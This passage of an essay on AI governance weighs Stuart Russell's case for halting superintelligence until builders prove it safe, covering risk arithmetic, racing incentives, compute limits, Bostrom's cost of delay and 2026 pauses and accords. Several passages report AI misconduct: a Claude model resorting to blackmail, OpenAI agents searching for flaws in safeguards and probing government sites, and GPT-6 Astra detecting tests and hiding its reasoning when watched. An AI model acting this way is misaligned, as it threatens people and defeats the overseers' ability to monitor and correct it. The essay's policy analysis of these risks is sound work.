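Testing alone could not show that a risk is this small. If a system runs for *n* years without a disaster, people can be 95 percent confident only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*. To show that it is below 1 in 100 million, they would need about 300 million years without a disaster. They could run many copies at once, but copies of one model may all fail together, and people might not recover from a single failure. Irving argues that people won't know the answers to the most important questions about AI until it is too late, which is certainly true of any answer that depends on watching a superintelligence.

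Engineers usually calculate very small risks by multiplying larger ones. If a reactor has a dangerous fault once in 100 years, and each of its three independent safeguards fails one time in 100, a disaster should happen once in 100 million years. But if one flaw makes all three safeguards fail together, one time in 100, a disaster should happen once in 10,000 years. OpenAI's agents, unlike a reactor, searched for such flaws.

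A convincing answer would therefore need to give reasons to think both that the machine won't try to get past its safeguards and that the safeguards would hold. A proof that the machine can't alter a separate shutdown module would help, as would an understanding of how training shapes a machine's aims. Regulators would also need people who don't work for the builder to check the argument.

Russell sometimes asks for certainty. He wants people to be "absolutely sure" before they board the aeroplane in his analogy, and he told NDTV that countries need "cast-iron guarantees". No engineer can honestly promise that about a real machine. His figure of 1 in 100 million is more useful because somebody might one day meet it.

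### Whether safety research needs stronger systems

One objection to stopping is that researchers can learn to control powerful AI only by studying it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both hope that stronger models will work out how to make later ones safe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, repeated the idea in September, although he also called racing towards self-improving AI risky.

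This argument has some merit. Nobody could have found out how to stop Claude resorting to blackmail without a model capable of blackmail. But as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, if companies stopped building more powerful systems tomorrow, people could still use and study today's. Those systems still contain plenty that nobody understands.

At some point researchers might learn all they can from existing models, and a complete ban on stronger ones would then hold back safety work. Regulators could instead let researchers build slightly stronger systems one at a time, and require a separate safety case for each. This would be slower than the companies would like, but it would still produce the evidence they say they need.

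Handing the problem to a stronger AI is harder to defend, as Aguirre's story of the fern illustrates. Fortune reports that executives also argue that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions more often, although the consequences can be worse when they don't. For example, if a new model strays half as often but does ten times as much damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

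### Rivals who would carry on

Russell accepts that a company that stopped alone might achieve nothing. In February 2026 he told AFP that he thinks the head of every major AI company wants to disarm but can't do so "unilaterally" (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*). In Noema's *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, he says that investors would fire anyone who held back a system until the control problem was solved. He adds that Amodei and Demis Hassabis have both said they would stop if everyone else did. According to Rodriguez, OpenAI said in 2025 that it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar ones.

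Gilman, in *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each of two companies gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each company does better by racing, so both race and each gets 1 instead of 3.

The payoffs change if both companies believe that an uncontrolled superintelligence would be a disaster whoever built it. Racing alone is then worth 0 instead of 4, and neither company has a reason to race as long as it trusts the other to stop. Russell's reply to the worry about China depends on this. He told NDTV that a system beyond anyone's control is a risk to every country, so agreeing on minimum standards is in everyone's interest. Countries did agree to ban CFCs, the refrigerant gases that were destroying the ozone layer.

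Manufacturers had substitutes for CFCs, however, and a country gained little by cheating, whereas one that cheated on AI might expect to gain a great deal. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Too little, too late*. Someone who believes that will want to race, even if he is shown that superintelligence is dangerous, unless he also believes that his own side couldn't control it either.

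David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that laboratories wanting to slow down don't need anyone's permission. Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible* reports that he sees their calls for government action as requests for protection from competition. Amodei replies that laboratories would at least need a waiver from competition law, because a joint slowdown might count as illegal collusion. Sacks is right that any company could stop tomorrow, but that wouldn't protect anyone from the companies that continued, which is the purpose of the stopping rule.

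### Checking who complies

Companies and governments would agree to stop only if they could tell whether the others had stopped too. To make this possible, Aguirre proposes requiring companies to measure and report the computing power they use, and setting a legal limit on how much anyone can use to train or run a single system. Security features in the chips would help enforce the limit. He thinks this is feasible because only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware.

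Russell also wants safety locks built into chips. In November 2026 he told ERR that manufacturers must do this because nobody can stop software from spreading once it is freely available. He wants a cryptographic off switch, with a code that a dangerous system couldn't crack, disable or get rid of by copying itself. He admits that this is technically difficult.

A limit on computing power would gradually lose its effect. If regulators set it at a tenth of what a superintelligence would need today, and researchers halved that need every year, the limit would stop working after a little over three years. Regulators could keep lowering it, but they would eventually restrict ordinary uses as well. Many chips already in data centres also lack locks to enforce a limit. And a secret project might be able to start from stolen models. According to Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves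 us from AI disaster*, it seems entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing models from American companies.

Checks on hardware could therefore make the rule enforceable for some years, especially against projects that need enormous data centres, but probably not forever. Russell told Sinha that if thousands of developers could build AGI, the chance that one would produce something more capable and less safe would keep rising. August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, doubts that anyone can slow the race and looks for a form of oversight that doesn't need the industry's permission.

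### The cost of waiting

Russell accuses governments of letting companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth". In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom says that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition. The condition is ageing and disease, which will kill everyone now alive unless somebody finds a cure.

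Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist. In one simple calculation, they have about 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds, and they live about 1,400 years. Building it then raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills them is below about 97 percent, since a 3 percent chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years. In his fuller models, which allow for progress in safety, the best course is often to move quickly until AGI is within reach, then pause briefly before putting it fully to use. He also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

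This objection is serious because deaths during a delay are irreversible too. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population. Suppose, very generously, that superintelligence would prevent all those deaths at once. Among people now alive, a year's delay would then save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it reduced the chance that superintelligence kills everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. Cutting the risk from 10 percent to 5 percent would save 400 million expected lives, enough to justify waiting more than six years.

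But on the same assumptions, once the risk had fallen to 1 percent, it would be worth waiting at most 16 months to remove the rest. So Bostrom's reasoning supports a substantial delay at today's estimates of the risk, but it also supports going ahead long before the risk falls to Russell's limit of 1 in 100 million a year.

Those who want to wait longer can reject the assumptions. A superintelligence might not cure ageing, or the cure might take decades to test and distribute. The interests of future generations may count as well. Patients normally decide for themselves whether to have an operation, whereas a few companies would be deciding about superintelligence for everyone.

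Specialised AI systems could also provide many of the benefits. Ralston (2026), in *Stop!*, agrees that advanced AI will save lives, but argues that this doesn't require general superintelligence. His examples are self-driving cars and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Aguirre makes a similar case for AI tools that lack the full combination of autonomy, generality and high intelligence. The argument is stronger for some diseases than others, since nobody knows whether specialised tools could cure ageing.

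Developing AI quickly could delay its benefits. The Straits Times' *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026) warns that a disaster could provoke a furious backlash and excessive regulation. Russell told Sinha that without safety there would be no air travel, because nobody would board. He calls the supposed conflict between safety and innovation "a complete fallacy". That goes too far, because a strict test would keep some useful and harmless systems off the market for years.

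### If nobody can pass the test

Russell admits that companies probably couldn't meet his conditions today. He told Sinha that nobody understands how the systems work, so the only thing anyone could prove is that they are unsafe. With the companies' present methods, he said, the systems "are never going to be safe". Critics can fairly say that his test amounts to a permanent ban.

Russell replies that the public shouldn't have to accept a danger because a company can't remove it. He says he has heard the opposite stated explicitly, that the human race isn't allowed to protect itself if companies can't work out how to comply. He told the World Economic Forum that nobody would accept the same excuse from the operator of a nuclear plant that kept exploding. If there is no way to keep power over a superintelligence, the rule ought to produce a permanent ban.

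The objection is stronger against a test that requires the wrong thing. Nobody can currently prove that a chatbot will never defame a real person, so Russell's red lines might take ordinary chatbots off the market, even though courts can deal with defamation after it happens. Aguirre proposes stricter requirements for more dangerous systems, so that only the most capable would need extensive guarantees before anyone built them. Such a rule would leave most of the industry alone.

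A ban on present methods might also lead to better ones. Russell told the Senate forum that his requirements would push developers to do more research on making AI predictable and controllable. Companies that could make trillions of dollars from a safe superintelligence would have a strong reason to look for one. As long as people were still in charge, they could relax these requirements if they later thought them too strict.

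### Barriers and speed limits in 2026

The American government showed in June that it could stop a release quickly. Gilman reports that the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Fable 5 three days after release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Ainauten reports instead that the White House restricted foreigners' access and Anthropic then shut down the model entirely. The government lifted its restrictions within weeks. It had acted only after the release and had not required Anthropic to show beforehand that the model was safe.

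Rodriguez says that in August OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model, GPT-6 Astra. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. They told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Russell's rule, the builder has to show that a system is safe, so this doubt would have been a reason not to release it.

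Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). This is closer to Russell's rule because the pause ends when a condition is met, not on a set date. But OpenAI chose the condition and would itself judge whether it had been met.

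Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees of the leading laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted it to be possible to slow development, but did not ask anyone to slow it.

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, agreeing common standards among companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching an understanding with authoritarian states. InternetUA reports that he compared this to the safety car in Formula 1, which makes every driver slow down without stopping the race. He said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress. This was still a marked change from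 earlier in the year, when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, read Amodei as saying that others would go ahead regardless.

Russell replied that slowing down was the wrong idea. He told NDTV that Amodei had been heading for a cliff at 60 miles an hour and now proposed to do 40. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a company could pass only by showing that its system had the necessary safety properties. In InternetUA's account, he compared going without such a barrier to Boeing releasing a new aircraft every year and hoping there would be time to finish the tests. He thinks companies should wait if certification takes longer than a year.

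Amodei and Russell are closer than this suggests. Amodei also wrote that a model that reaches a certain level of capability should need certificates showing that it meets safety criteria, and Russell acknowledged that this is the kind of barrier he wants. Slowing down has some value too. If the cliff is 60 miles away, driving at 40 miles an hour instead of 60 gives the passengers an extra half hour, which could be enough to build the barrier. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives roughly this reason for slowing down now. He thinks people should probably do so until they have the security and governance to brake later, when it matters most.

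Governments were less interested. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Later that month the two countries agreed to a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This may be a necessary start, but it doesn't commit either country to stopping anything.

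On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on superintelligence. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) describes an agreement on internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Even if an auditor found that a company couldn't control its system, the company could still decide to go ahead. Russell wants to take that decision away from the companies.

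### Public pressure and the new Congress

*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) goes further than Amodei's proposal and urges governments to ban superintelligence without waiting for another warning shot. In November Ralston appealed to the people building frontier AI to stop until they had clear evidence that self-improving systems were safe. *We need all hands on deck to head off AI risks* (Scott, 2026) reports that by early December the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio had written an open letter asking workers at frontier AI companies to consider leaving. Resignations could slow a company down, but the employees most worried about safety would probably leave first, and they may be the most likely to raise the alarm from inside.

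A law would bind everyone in the country, and voters seem to want one. Wiblin cites polls in which 67 percent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 percent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if the rules slow development. But they support regulation in general, and some of them might oppose a ban that put their own jobs or savings at risk.

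The Democrats won at least 250 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 in the Senate in November's elections. An AI bill would need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and Wiblin thinks it could probably get them. But Trump could veto it, and overriding him would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for the bill, up to 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators would have to join them.

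Wiblin expects narrower measures to have a better chance, such as making companies protect their models from theft before they train more powerful ones. There may also be enough support for protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents to Congress and requiring "kill switches". None of these would stop a company from building a superintelligence, but the theft-prevention requirement has the form of Russell's rule because a company would have to meet a safety condition before continuing.
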